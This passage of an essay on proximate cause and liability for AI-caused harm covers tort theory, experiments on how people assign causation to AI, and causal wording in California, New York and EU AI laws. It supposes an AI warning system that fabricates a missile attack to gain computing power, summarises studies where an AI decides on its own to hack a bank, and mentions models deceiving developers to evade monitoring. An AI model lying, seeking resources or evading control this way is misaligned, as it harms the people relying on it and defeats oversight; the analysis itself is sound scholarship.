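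Wright accepts Seavey's maxim but thinks that harm within the risk is a bad way to apply it, since its supporters have to keep adding exceptions. Under the "eggshell skull" rule, a person who strikes someone lightly must pay for the full injury, even if a hidden condition made the victim die from a blow that would otherwise have left a bruise. Rescuers can recover damages whether or not anybody could have foreseen them. And under the test, it doesn't matter how the harm came about, because almost no accident happens exactly as anyone would have predicted.

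Ignoring the manner can also make the test too harsh on defendants. Suppose a builder carelessly blocks a pavement, a pedestrian steps into the road, and a driver who hates her runs her over on purpose. The obstruction was dangerous because pedestrians could be hit by a car, so the test seems to make the builder liable, even though the driver murdered her. Moore makes the same complaint using the example of a man who lights a fuse beside a prison wall, knowing that the blast will kill a guard. The fuse goes out, and a passing stranger relights it for the pleasure of seeing an explosion. The guard's death is the harm that the first man foresaw, but under standard legal doctrine he did not cause it.

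Wright proposes a "risk playout" limit instead. A harm falls within this limit if one of the foreseeable dangers came about and was still unfolding when the harm occurred, even if the harm doesn't match any description. His example is a 1938 New York case in which a careless collision left a taxi wedged among the loosened stones of a building. When people removed the taxi some minutes later, stones fell and killed someone. Everything had come to rest before they moved the taxi, but the danger created by the crash was still there.

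The idea works well in the missile-warning case. The danger from the false report lasts until somebody corrects it. The second radar station might have reported a clear sky, and everyone might have stood down. If the leader had then started a war a month later because the scare was humiliating, the contractor could fairly say that its risk had ended. The test is harder to apply when the danger fades slowly. In *Union Pump v. Allbritton* (1995), a defective pump caught fire at a Texas plant. Two hours later, after the fire was out, an employee took a shortcut over a pipe rack that was still wet from the firefighting, and fell. The Texas Supreme Court thought the crisis had passed, but a lawyer could argue that the water on the pipe rack was part of the crisis.

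Wright's limit is even harder to apply to information. Petrol vapour disperses and loosened stones fall or stay put, but instructions for a nerve agent are as dangerous in twenty years as on the day the model wrote them. If the man had saved them and used them at the age of sixty, the risk the model created would still have existed. Under Wright's limit, the developer of a model that gives dangerous knowledge to the public may therefore stay responsible indefinitely, unless something else ends that responsibility.

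Moore and Heidi Hurd, another legal philosopher, reject the harm-within-the-risk test because they believe that our basic moral duties are duties not to cause certain harms, and that risk is secondary. As evidence, they observe that some reasons justify risking someone's death but not killing them. Getting to work on time can justify driving there despite the risk of hitting a pedestrian, but it can't justify running one over. Wright replies that there is no absolute duty not to cause death, however accidentally, and that killing an attacker in self-defence is often justified. This weakens the argument but doesn't quite refute it, because Moore and Hurd could add exceptions to the duty.

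They also call the test incoherent. Judge Learned Hand's 1947 formula for negligence shows one way it might be. Under the formula, it is careless to omit a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose that checking the warning system costs $1 million. The check would prevent $700,000 of expected loss from false alarms (for example, a one-in-a-million chance of losing $700 billion) and $600,000 of expected loss from leaked secrets. Neither danger alone would justify the check, but together they do. If the check is skipped and a false alarm then destroys a city, it would be absurd to deny that this was one of the risks that made skipping it careless. But if every danger that adds to the total counts, then a danger that adds one dollar of expected loss counts too, and almost no harm is outside the risk.

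Oberdiek (2014), in *Putting (and Keeping) Proximate Cause in Its Place*, defends the test as coherent and morally sound, but only if it is understood in moral terms from the start. He thinks moral premises are needed even to show that it makes sense. In the example, somebody has to judge that the contractor owed it to other people to prevent a nuclear launch, but not to prevent the loss of a dollar's worth of stationery. This seems a good answer to the charge of incoherence, but it also means that people who disagree about what developers owe the public cannot use the test to settle where to stop tracing causes.

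### Tracing back until someone absorbs the responsibility

Abrams thinks a court should start with the injury and work back, one cause at a time, until it reaches somebody who can fully answer for the harm. The search ends there because no responsibility is left to assign. If a court instead starts with a careless act and follows its effects forward, it has no obvious place to stop, and Abrams thinks much of the difficulty comes from this approach.

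*Scott v. Shepherd* (1773) shows the method most clearly. Shepherd threw a lit firework into a crowded market. Willis picked it up and threw it away to protect himself, Ryal did the same, and it exploded in Scott's face. Working back from Scott, the court comes first to Ryal and then to Willis, who both acted to get rid of a danger and are not liable for the injury. It then comes to Shepherd, who is liable, and stops there without considering whoever sold him the firework.

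In the missile-warning case, the search begins with the crew who launched the missile. They had no reason to doubt their order, so the search moves to the leader, who was careless and bears some of the responsibility. The officer bears none, having had no radar screen, so the search continues to the ministry that removed the screen and to the contractor. If they were also careless, they share the remaining responsibility, and the search may never reach the company. If the leader had known that the alarm was false, the search would have ended with the leader.

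The number of people and years between a cause and the catastrophe doesn't affect where the search stops. Suppose an engineer at the company had secretly built the false alarm into the model twenty years earlier, and everyone since then had taken every reasonable precaution. The search would pass through all of them and stop at the engineer. It would not stop at the inventor of the transistor, whose work was just as necessary for the catastrophe but who did nothing wrong.

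Abrams argues that the rule is fair. A man who shoots someone should not owe less because a shop sold him the gun. If everyone who wrongfully contributed to a harm shared the damages, each would owe only a trivial amount. The rule also fits the complaints people could make against each other. Someone forced by threats to hit a stranger can complain against whoever threatened him, but a gunman has no complaint against the shop that sold him the gun.

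A court that relies on foreseeability may decide such cases differently. In 2015 Christal McGee was driving at 107 miles per hour while using a Snapchat filter that displayed the car's speed. She hit another driver and severely injured him. Snapchat's terms banned illegal use of the filter, and the company warned users in a pop-up message not to use it while driving. The Georgia Supreme Court revived the victim's claim against Snapchat in 2022 because a prudent designer might have foreseen such an accident. Abrams thinks McGee should bear all the responsibility because she drove recklessly, unless the filter reduced her capacity to choose. Most AI companies would prefer Abrams's view, since their terms of use also forbid the most harmful uses of their systems.

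They would not escape entirely, however. Abrams accepts that a duty to prevent a particular wrong survives when somebody commits it. A shop that sells a gun without the required background check may have to pay the victim if the gunman has disappeared, and could then recover the whole sum from him. On this view, the man with the nerve agent owes everything to the victims' families, and the company is a kind of guarantor if it had a duty to block his request. He probably couldn't pay for forty deaths, so the company might end up paying for nearly all of them.

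Stopping at a later human choice suits compensation, because a debt can be paid off. It is less useful for forecasting, because an AI model can make malicious attacks more common even if the attacker is fully to blame for a particular one.

### When the AI system makes the choice

Now suppose that the warning system, rather than a person, makes the later choice, and that it invents the attack. The contractor has instructed it to report only what its sensors show, and its internal records show that it had correctly concluded there was no attack. It sent the false report because alarming reports had brought it more computing power in the past. Nobody at the company or the contractor wanted this or programmed the system to lie. Could the company say that the system's own decision broke the causal chain?

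There is a reasonable argument that the system's lie could start a new causal chain, as a human's can. The system had accurate information, chose one option out of several, and acted under no threat. If a human analyst had sent the same report to get a promotion, lawyers would call the lie free, deliberate and informed. One objection is that the system only did what its training had led it to do. But if Moore is right, the analyst's choices have causes too. Anyone who accepts this but still treats the analyst's lie as the start of a new chain needs another reason for treating the system differently.

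One possible reason is that the system is not a responsible agent. Courts do not let the acts of small children break a causal chain, and they treat the acts of animals in much the same way. In *Brown v. Travelers Indemnity Co.* (1947), a careless driver hit a cow, which lay stunned on the road, then got up and injured his wife. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held that the cow's behaviour did not relieve the driver of responsibility. It is hard to say whether an advanced AI system is more like the analyst or the cow, and the answer may change as the systems do. Another reason is that a later act breaks the chain only if it is independent of any motive that the earlier actor supplied. If the company's training led the system to seek computing power, the company helped to supply the motive for the lie.

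Abrams's method gives a simpler answer, because a wrongdoer absorbs responsibility only if the victim could in principle hold that wrongdoer liable. The survivors cannot sue software, so we trace responsibility past it to the people who built and installed it. A legislature could change this by making AI systems themselves liable. But unless it also required them to hold money or insurance, a developer could avoid paying damages by giving each system a legal identity and no assets.

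The most convincing reply applies whatever the system is. A main reason to take care with a system that makes its own decisions is that it may make bad ones. If it does, the developer is like the borrower who left the key in the car, and the system's freedom excuses the developer no more than the thief's freedom excuses the borrower. Comparing the system to a human doesn't help the developer much either, because an employer often has to answer for an analyst who lies at work, however freely the analyst chose to lie.

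The developer also could not easily claim to be surprised. Hubinger, a researcher at an AI company, has publicly warned that AI could exterminate humanity, so the industry would struggle to call a deceptive system extraordinary. Even if the developer expected some bad behaviour but not this behaviour, selling a system whose behaviour nobody can predict for use in a nuclear command post is a reason to call the developer careless. The law has a precedent for going further. On the view Wright prefers, people who keep something exceptionally dangerous are liable if it escapes, however unexpected the cause.

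The reply is weaker when someone else has changed the system. If the ministry had retrained it to be more alarmist, or had switched off a monitor that the company insisted on, the company could point to that decision, and the ordinary rules about later human acts would apply. The reply also works only against a developer who failed to take proper care. If the company had taken all reasonable care, it would owe nothing under a negligence rule, but that would be because it was careful, not because the system was autonomous.

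### How the description changes what was foreseeable

A risk can be described very broadly, as "the system might do something bad", or very narrowly, as "the system might invent a missile attack to get more computing power". Both describe what happened, but a developer is much more likely to have foreseen the first. The same choice arises in the original missile-warning case, where the system made the false report by mistake. The probabilities below are invented estimates that a well-informed person might have given when the company sold its model.

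| Description of the harm | Chance at the time of sale |
|---|---|
| Somebody suffers harm because of a customer's use of the model | 1 in 2 |
| A false report from the model leads to military action | 1 in 1,000 |
| A false report from the model leads to a nuclear launch | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| A false report leads to the destruction of this city, on this night, after the leader refuses to wait | Less than 1 in 1,000,000,000 |

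Each description adds detail to the one above it, so the chance can only fall or stay the same. If a court counts a harm as foreseeable when its chance is at least 1 in 10,000, this one was foreseeable to the company under the first two descriptions but not the last two. All four are true of the same event, so the survivors' lawyer will describe it broadly as military action, while the company's lawyer will specify the city and the leader.

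Judges have made the same choice without numbers. In *Mauney v. Gulf Refining Co.* (1942), a fire broke out at a Mississippi filling station and people nearby shouted that it was about to explode. A woman in a café across the street ran to pick up her small son, fell over a chair and later had a miscarriage. The court held that the company was not liable because it could not have foreseen that she would fall over a chair. If the court had asked whether people might hurt themselves running away from a fire, she would have had a much better case. Similarly, in *The Wagon Mound*, the trial judge found that the charterers could have foreseen damage to the wharf from spilled oil, but not damage by fire.

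Measuring the increase in probability does not avoid this, because someone still has to choose the outcome. For example, selling the model might double the chance of a nuclear launch but barely change the chance of deaths from war in general.

The harm-within-the-risk test works a little better than foreseeability alone, because it ties the description of the harm to the reason for taking care. Judges can look for that reason in documents from before the disaster. If the company's contract banned the use of its model in warning systems because a false alarm could start a nuclear war, then the harm should be described as a launch after a false alarm, and the leader's impatience is a detail. But a company that expects judges to read its contracts has a motive to leave out anything so specific. Judges would then have to ask what a careful company would have written, and how broad or narrow that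 imagined warning was would depend on the judge.

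## How people judge near and distant causes when AI is involved

Jurors seldom get a precise rule for deciding when a cause is too remote. *Causation and the Silly Norm Effect* points out that courts leave much of the meaning of a word like "reasonable" to ordinary people; American states explain that word to juries in many different ways. Forecasters who read "caused by AI", and voters who hear it after a disaster, are in much the same position. All of them apply their own cut-off, usually without stating it. Psychologists study these cut-offs by telling people short stories and asking who or what caused the outcome. An assessor who knows the results can predict where an audience will stop tracing causes, and may notice the same habits in their own judgement.

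### Experiments before AI

People tend to pick the most recent event as the cause. Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues tested this in *The good, the bad, and the timely* (2014) with a story about Alice and Zoe, whose company has a computer with a fault nobody knows about. If two people are logged in at once, the computer sends an empty email to an address that doesn't exist. When Alice and Zoe logged in at the same moment, 81.5 percent of participants said that both had caused the email. When Alice logged in first, only 42.5 percent said both, and 40 percent named Zoe alone. Both logins were necessary for the email, so the but-for test gives no reason to pick the second over the first.

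Neither login depended on the other, however. In earlier work that Reuter and colleagues describe, people tended to name the first event as the cause when each event brought about the next, as with falling dominoes. One explanation is that people choose the event that most raised the probability of the outcome. The first domino's fall makes it nearly certain that the last will fall, whereas Alice's login had little effect until Zoe logged in.

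People also favour human acts over natural events when they pick causes. Hart and Honoré said so long before anyone tested it experimentally, and *Selecting Explanations from Causal Chains* (Hilton, McClure and Sutton, 2010) confirmed it. *Judgments of Cause and Blame* (Lagnado and Channon, 2008) found that participants rated intentional and foreseeable acts as more causal, and more blameworthy, than unintended acts or physical events.

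Breaking a rule affects how people judge causes even when the rule is unrelated to the harm. In another version of the login story, only Alice may log in during the morning, so that somebody is always free to answer the telephone. Zoe breaks this rule and logs in first, Alice follows, and the computer deletes work emails containing important customer information. When the first person broke the rule and the second kept it, the preference for the later person as the cause almost disappeared.

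Finally, people care how easily a chain of events could have failed. In *Causal Responsibility and Robust Causation*, Grinfeld, Lagnado and colleagues (2020) showed 102 people a game in which a player throws a dart to earn dice and wins if the dice add up to at least six. A poor throw earns one die and wins in 1 of 6 possible rolls, a middling throw earns two and wins in 26 of 36, and a good throw earns three and wins in 206 of 216. Participants held the player more responsible for a win when more of the possible rolls would have won. In later experiments, the researchers held the probability of success constant and varied only the range of circumstances in which the act would have worked. A wider range still raised ratings of responsibility but not of causal strength, so this effect may have more to do with credit and blame than with causation.

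In the missile-warning case, the false report led to the city's destruction only because a screen was missing and the leader was impatient. People would probably hold the contractor less responsible for the destruction than if any officer and any leader would have reacted to the report in the same way.

### An AI that hacks a bank

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, by María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado, applies these methods to AI in five studies. Participants in Britain and the United States, recruited through the online platform Prolific, read that somebody had hacked hundreds of accounts at a bank and caused losses of millions of dollars. The story involved a user called Henry Brown and a widely used AI system. Participants rated each of them from 0 to 100 as a cause of the losses, and also for blame and for how far they could have foreseen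 the outcome. The ratings were separate, so both could score 100. These are the average causal ratings, rounded:

| Version of the story | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: user asks for money, AI decides to hack | 42 | 80 | |
| Study 2: user tells AI to hack | 82 | 62 | |
| Study 2: user asks for money, AI decides to hack | 51 | 80 | |
| Study 2: AI decides by itself to get money and to hack | 48 | 78 | |
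| Study 3: AI tells user to hack | 84 | 56 | |
| Study 3: AI asks for money, user decides to hack | 93 | 27 | |
| Study 4: user tells AI to hack | 86 | 54 | 78 |
| Study 4: user asks for money, AI decides to hack | 38 | 73 | 82 |
| Study 5: user tells AI to hack | 89 | 52 (language model), 57 (tool) | |
| Study 5: user asks for money, AI decides to hack | 25 | 69 (language model), 78 (tool) | |

In the first study, 50 participants judged a case in which Brown asked an AI to "generate money quickly" and the AI decided on its own to break into bank accounts. Participants rated the AI as more of a cause than Brown (80.4 versus 42.2) and blamed it more (78.4 versus 45). This result alone is weak evidence about the effect of distance, because the AI was the last link in the chain and also the only one to break the law or intend the hacking.

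Participants also estimated how likely the losses would have been without each contributor. In the story, Brown's request triggered the hacking, so on a strict but-for test the estimate for him should be close to zero. The average estimate was 38.3 for Brown and 16.1 for the AI. Perhaps participants assumed the AI would eventually have done the same for another user.

In the second study, about 160 people each read one of three versions. In one, Brown told the AI to get the money by breaking into accounts at the bank. The AI still carried out the crime, so Brown was still further from the losses, but the order of the ratings reversed. Participants rated Brown 82 as a cause and the AI 62.2. The gap in blame was wider, at 86.7 for Brown and 47.4 for the AI.

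By contrast, in an experiment where both parties were human, Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado (2024), in *Attribution of Responsibility between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events*, found that people generally considered the person who carried out the act to be the cause, rather than the one who instigated it. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI under instruction as having little freedom to refuse, and so treat whoever gave the order as the cause.

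In the third version, Brown asked the AI for nothing. He told it about his political projects and his wish to fund a campaign, and it concluded that money would increase its own influence. People still rated him 48 as a cause and 49 for blame, nearly the same as when he had asked for money. He did nothing obvious to deserve these ratings, so a rating in the forties may not mean that people would hold someone accountable.

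### Swapping the roles

The third study reversed the roles of the human and the AI. The researchers recruited 160 people. About half read that a rogue AI had told Brown to hack the bank and that he did it without help. They rated him about 84 as a cause and the AI 56. The others read that the AI had told Brown only to generate money and that hacking was his own idea. They rated him about 93 and the AI 27.

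People rated a human higher than an AI even when the act and its distance from the losses were the same. A human who ordered the hacking scored 82, compared with 56 for an AI that gave the same order. A human who chose to hack and did it scored 93, compared with 80 for an AI that did so.

This matters for catastrophes in which an AI system works through people. If a model encouraged a group to seek power and the group decided on its own to release a virus, the results suggest that the public would attribute little of the catastrophe to the model. A forecaster with a different cut-off might attribute much of it to the model, for example because the group would never have formed without the model's encouragement.

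### Adding a developer and dividing the AI

The fourth study, again with 160 recruits, introduced the AI's developer. In the version where Brown ordered the hacking, the developer's own tests had shown that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, but it released the system to beat its competitors. Participants rated Brown 85.7 as a cause and the developer 77.9, a difference that could be due to chance. In the version where the AI chose to hack, the developer had failed to test it properly. Participants rated the developer 81.8 as a cause and the AI 73.3, which could also be a chance difference, while Brown received 38.1. They also blamed the developer more than the AI, by 82.2 to 68.5.

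So a company that acted long before the harm, and did not want it, scored about as high as whoever chose to commit the crime. The developer acted earliest, but it was no more steps from the harm than Brown, because releasing the system and making the request each led directly to the AI's act. A limit on years and a limit on steps would therefore treat the developer differently.

Carro and Lagnado conclude that the developer's presence draws causal responsibility away from the user and not from the AI. They compare Brown's score of 38.1 in the fourth study with his 50.9 in the second, where he made the same request. But the second study mentioned his political campaign and the fourth did not. The first study didn't mention it either, and Brown scored 42.2 there, about four points higher than in the fourth. A difference that small could easily be chance in samples of this size. The fourth study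 also made Brown look careless, because he left the AI unsupervised while he shopped for groceries. This may have raised his score and hidden some of the developer's effect.

In the same study, participants who read that Brown had ordered the hacking rated him 85.7 as a cause, yet put the chance that the losses would have happened without him at 58.8. So when they called him a cause, they can't have meant simply that the losses depended on him.

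In the fifth study, with 160 participants, the researchers described the AI as two parts: a language model that interpreted the request and planned the steps, and an "agentic tool" that retrieved passwords and moved the money. When Brown ordered the hacking, he scored 88.7, and the two parts scored 51.8 and 56.7. When the hacking was the AI's idea, the tool scored 78.4, the model 68.7 and Brown 25.

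The tool's score was almost the same as the 79.5 that the undivided AI received in the second study. The paper reports that dividing the AI lowered its rating to 68.7, but that figure is for the language model alone. Brown's rating did fall, by 17 points from the 42.2 he received in the first study with the same request and without the campaign. A drop that large is unlikely to be chance. The researchers had added only a more detailed account of how the AI worked. This suggests that a lawyer might sway a jury by describing an AI system in more detail, even if the law set no limit on causal steps.

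### Distance against autonomy

In every version where Brown ordered the hacking, he was further from the losses than the AI but scored higher, by about 20 points in the second study and by more than 30 in the fourth and fifth. This would not happen if people cut off causes by counting steps, because the party nearest to the losses would then always score highest. Nearness seems to matter mainly between two parties of the same kind, such as the language model and the tool, or the two humans in the experiment by Cheung and colleagues.

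The ratings suggest a different cut-off. People rated the AI, or each of its parts, above 65 in every version where the AI both chose to hack and did the hacking, and lower in every other version. A person who used this cut-off would attribute a rogue AI's attack to AI and most cases of misuse to the user, however many steps there were.

Carro and Lagnado propose that when the middle link in a chain reliably follows instructions, people treat it as a mechanism and name whoever started it as the cause. When the middle link has discretion, the connection between the first link and the outcome is weaker. This explanation fits the idea that a cause is stronger the more it raises the probability of the outcome. Suppose that an AI told to hack does so 95 times in 100, an AI told to make money hacks 5 times in 100, and neither hacks unprompted. The explicit order then raises the probability of hacking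 by 0.95 and the vague request raises it by 0.05. Brown's ratings in the second study, 82 and 51, are in the same order but much closer together. The explanation also fits the lower rating for an AI that gives an order to a human, because humans can refuse. It fits less well with Brown's rating of 48 when Brown made no request.

Breaking a norm probably matters too, since the developer rated so highly had either ignored its tests or run too few. The studies included no careful developer for comparison, so they cannot show how much of the rating came from carelessness.

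### From a hacked bank to a destroyed city

These stories differ greatly from a nuclear launch. The participants were native English speakers who rated a written story online, without hearing from lawyers or deliberating with other jurors. The harm in the story was purely financial. The size of the harm could affect people's judgments in ways that are hard to predict. In the login experiment, for instance, people were more likely to say that neither woman had caused the outcome when it was bad than when it was good or neutral, presumably because neither could have foreseen it.

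The missile-warning case also differs from the bank hack because the leader who ordered the launch believed a false report, while whoever hacked the bank knew what was happening. Lagnado and Channon's findings about intention suggest that people would see a deceived leader as less of a cause than a malicious one. This is only a guess, because none of the five studies includes a case where an AI misleads a human about the facts.

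Results about AI vary between settings too. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming Automated Vehicles in Difficult Situations*, found that people blamed the automated system more than human drivers. But Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, found that people blamed a robot less than a human or a corporation for the same farming decision. I would be wary of applying any number from a bank setting to a war.

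### Whether courts follow these judgements, and whether they should

Moore and the causal minimalists disagree about whether proximate cause is a matter of fact or of policy. Knobe and Shapiro think courts are mostly applying the ordinary concept of causation, which is already partly moral. On their account, people first judge whether an act was abnormal, meaning that it was rare or broke a rule. That judgement affects how much they see the act as a cause, which then helps them decide who is liable. The tort scholar Anthony Sebok, who reviewed their article for Jotwell, calls this a "sandwich", with a causal judgement between two moral ones. The reasoning is not circular, because the first moral judgement is only about the act and the second is about who should pay.

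In one of Knobe and Shapiro's examples, a receptionist keeps a supply of pens that assistants may take and professors may not. An assistant and a professor each take one, and the receptionist then has none left for an important message. People rate the professor as much more of a cause of the problem than the assistant. This could be because they want to blame the professor, so Knobe and Shapiro also use an example with a harmless outcome. Bill gets one of a pair of bookends and his wife Sue buys the other. People rate Sue as less of a cause of the couple owning the pair if Bill stole his bookend than if he bought it. Nobody is to blame for owning a pair of bookends, so a wish to blame does not easily explain the difference.

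The psychologist Mark Alicke argues instead that people who want to blame somebody exaggerate that person's causal role. Reuter and colleagues found that whether an outcome was good or bad affected whom people named as its cause, even though nobody could have foreseen the outcome. This is hard to explain if only the breach of a norm matters. If Alicke is right, a juror who finds that a company caused the deaths may have already decided to blame it, so the causal finding is not an independent check on that decision.

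Knobe and Shapiro tested their account against cases in a standard textbook on torts. They predict that a later act will relieve an earlier wrongdoer of liability only if the later act was more abnormal. In *Henningsen v. Markowitz* (1928), a shop illegally sold an air rifle to a thirteen-year-old boy. His mother hid it badly, he found it, and a shot blinded a younger child in one eye. The court held the shop liable. This fits the prediction because hiding a gun badly is no more abnormal than illegally selling it to a child.

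The prediction fails when the earlier party had a duty to guard against crime. A hotel that leaves its safe unlocked is liable for stolen jewellery, although theft is worse than carelessness. Knobe and Shapiro suppose that ordinary people would make the same exception, but acknowledge that no study has tested this.

Sebok thinks the harm-within-the-risk test does better in the cases that matter most. Suppose an adult carelessly gives a child a loaded handgun, and the child drops it and breaks somebody's toe. That harm is outside the risk, like the toe cut by the can of nitroglycerin. But a child who drops something heavy is not behaving abnormally, so on Knobe and Shapiro's account the adult seems to be a proximate cause of the broken toe. *Some Doubts about Folk Jurisprudence* objects more generally that legal concepts belong to the officials who apply them, not to the public. Even if we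 want the law to reflect what citizens think, that does not show that it already does.

Even if courts follow ordinary intuition, they may be wrong to do so. Knobe and Shapiro partly defend the practice by arguing that a reasonable person plans for normal events, and that it would be unfair to make everyone take precautions against other people's worst behaviour. That is a good reason to care about some kinds of abnormality, but it does not justify holding Zoe's breach of a telephone rule against her when the computer deletes emails.

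Carro and Lagnado say that their results run counter to the "responsibility gap", the idea that people who deploy sufficiently autonomous AI systems may no longer be responsible for what the systems do. But the serious form of that worry is about whether anyone deserves the blame, and showing that people readily blame developers does not settle that. A survey also cannot show that describing the AI as two programs made Brown less responsible. If that description changed a jury's view of the user, the court would have good grounds to tell the jury to ignore it.

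## How AI laws word the causal link

A legislature can settle some of these questions before a jury hears a case by writing a causal phrase into a statute. California and New York have laws about harm to which an AI model would "materially contribute", and the European Union has one about harm to which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads". These laws require companies to plan for disasters or report them, not to compensate victims. That is a reason for the laws to cover more remote causes than a court would.

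### "Materially contribute" in California and New York

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on such a model "will materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

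- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"; or
- evades the control of its developer or user.

New York first passed its RAISE Act with different wording, then repealed and replaced that text. The new version, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same definition as California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has a third law that takes effect on the same day, with a "virtually identical" definition according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

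Neither the California text nor the New York one defines "materially contribute". English courts have used the same idea for decades. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a steelworker had breathed in some dust that his employer should have removed and some that it could not have prevented. The House of Lords held the employer liable for his lung disease because the dust it should have removed had materially contributed to the disease, and any contribution that was more than trivial was enough. American judges may read the phrase differently. If they read it this way, it works well in cases of overdetermination, since each of two simultaneous false reports would contribute to the launch.

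The word "materially" does not obviously exclude the inventor of the transistor, whose work also contributed substantially. The statutes exclude the inventor because they impose duties only on companies that train frontier models and count only three kinds of incident. This design seems sensible because much less then depends on the meaning of "materially".

The word "foreseeable" is a bigger problem. A developer has to report "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is foreseeable by definition. A company could therefore argue that it need not report a disaster of a kind nobody could have foreseen, even though a regulator would probably learn more from a report on such a disaster than from any other.

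### When a person stands between the model and the harm

A later human choice has opposite effects under the first two items on the list. The first requires "assistance", so there must be someone to assist, and that person's malice does not exclude the case. The second excludes cases in which a human was meaningfully supervising.

The missile-warning case fits neither item well. The false report contributed to more than 50 deaths, but a human analyst who made the same honest mistake would not be guilty of murder, and an officer and a leader both considered the report before anyone launched. The survivors' lawyer could argue that the officer's supervision was not "meaningful" once the ministry had removed the screen, but the mistake would still be an honest one. The system also did not evade anyone's control.

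The best argument for covering the case relies on the first item. Soldiers use "nuclear release" to mean permission to use nuclear weapons, and the system was there to give expert analysis to people who might have to grant it. But assisting someone normally means helping with something they are trying to do, and the leader was not trying to launch anything until the report arrived. On the more natural reading, the definition covers a model that helps a murderer and a model that kills on its own, but leaves out a model that misleads a well-meaning person into destroying a city.

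California's earlier bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), did not have this gap. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The bill covered harms "caused or materially enabled" by a model, including the use of a nuclear weapon with mass casualties. It applied whether or not the model had assisted anyone, so the destroyed city would have qualified.

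The first version of the RAISE Act attributed harm inflicted by an intervening person to the developer only under three conditions: the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was a foreseeable "probable consequence" of those activities, and reasonable precautions could have prevented the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls this standard narrower than California's. In the missile-warning case, the company's position would have depended on whether a launch was a probable consequence of selling the model, which is at least the relevant question. The current text has no such clause, so it relies on the list of incidents to limit attribution.

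The answer probably changes if the system invents the attack to get more computing power. The contractor had told it to report only what its sensors showed, so by lying it arguably evaded its user's control. The company would also have to report the incident under a separate rule in both states. That rule covers any "loss of control" of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, with no minimum number of victims. Another rule makes some deception reportable before it has hurt anybody, but only if the model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, whereas this system deceived the duty officer.

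The analysis above assumes that the warning system is not American. Both definitions exclude risks from the federal government's lawful activity, so a false alarm in a US command post would probably not be covered, even if the model had done something on the list.

### Instructions available elsewhere, and harm through another product

The nerve-agent case looks like a plain example of expert-level assistance with a chemical weapon. But the attack killed 40 people, and the threshold is more than 50 dead or seriously injured, so at least 11 survivors would need serious injuries for it to count. An attack in a crowded station would probably seriously injure far more than that. If it injured fewer than 11, the company's responsibility for planning and reporting would depend on the number of casualties, however direct the causal link was.

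Both states also exclude risks from a model's output if the information is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from another source. This works roughly like the but-for test, because the model made little difference if the man could have found the same instructions in a library. In the invented case he could not have found them elsewhere, so the exclusion does not apply.

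It is a rough substitute, though, because the test depends on what information was accessible, not on what this man would have done. Suppose that every fact in the instructions had appeared somewhere in 300 chemistry papers, and that the model picked out the twelve that mattered, put the steps in order and explained why his first batch had failed. He could not have done that without the model, although a patient expert could have. Whether the exclusion protects the company depends on whether the 300 papers are "substantially similar" in form to ordered instructions with help correcting mistakes. I think they are not, and the word "form" seems to support that reading. The exclusion also covers only information, so it would not protect the company if the model had ordered the ingredients for him.

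The other source cannot be a foundation model, the statutes' term for a broadly trained general-purpose model. So the company can excuse itself by showing that the same instructions were available in a library, but not by showing that a rival's chatbot would have given them. Under the but-for test, both companies could make that second argument, and neither would count as having contributed to the attack. Excluding it makes sense in a law about planning, because if each developer could point to the others, none would have to prepare.

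The exclusion for harm through other products covers harm that a frontier model causes "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute. It adds little, because the main definition already requires a material contribution, but it may reassure developers that a model's mere presence in a product is not enough to meet that definition. If the contractor's radar software had falsely reported the missiles and the model had only put the radar's findings into good English, the AI company could rely on the exclusion. In the original case the model itself misread the data, so the exclusion would not apply, even though the model was sold through a contractor.

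### "Directly or indirectly" in the EU AI Act

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of several harms, including serious damage to property and the death of a single person. The definition does not list actions that the system must have taken. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), published for consultation, interprets "directly or indirectly leads to" with a but-for test. An incident counts as a cause if, without it, the harm would not have occurred "in its concrete form".

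In one of the guidance's examples of indirect causation, an AI system misreads a medical image, a physician relies on it and chooses the wrong treatment, and the patient is harmed. The physician's decision does not end the tracing, but a "wrong, unexpected use" or an unexpected error by the user does. Running the same software on a horse would presumably count as such a use. The Commission does include misuse that the provider could reasonably have foreseen, so the limit resembles the courts' rule about who should have expected a later act.

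The test has the same weaknesses as the but-for test. If two hospital systems independently misread the same scan, and either mistake would have led to the same wrong treatment, then neither incident is causal on the Commission's wording, and neither provider has anything to report. The words "in its concrete form" create the opposite problem. They can make too many incidents count as causes, because they depend on fine distinctions between events that Lewis declined to draw in general. They also make it hard to excuse a provider on the ground that the information was already public, since an attack with a recipe from the library would have happened on another day or with a different batch, and the harm would have had another concrete form.

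The guidance is also unclear about how sure the provider has to be. It seems to accept cases where the harm was "reasonably likely" not to have occurred without the incident, and also cases where this was more probable than not. Those standards differ if a 30 percent chance counts as reasonably likely. The Act's wording supports the lower standard. The European Union's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) requires the provider to report immediately after establishing a causal link "or the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident, or ten days if someone has died.

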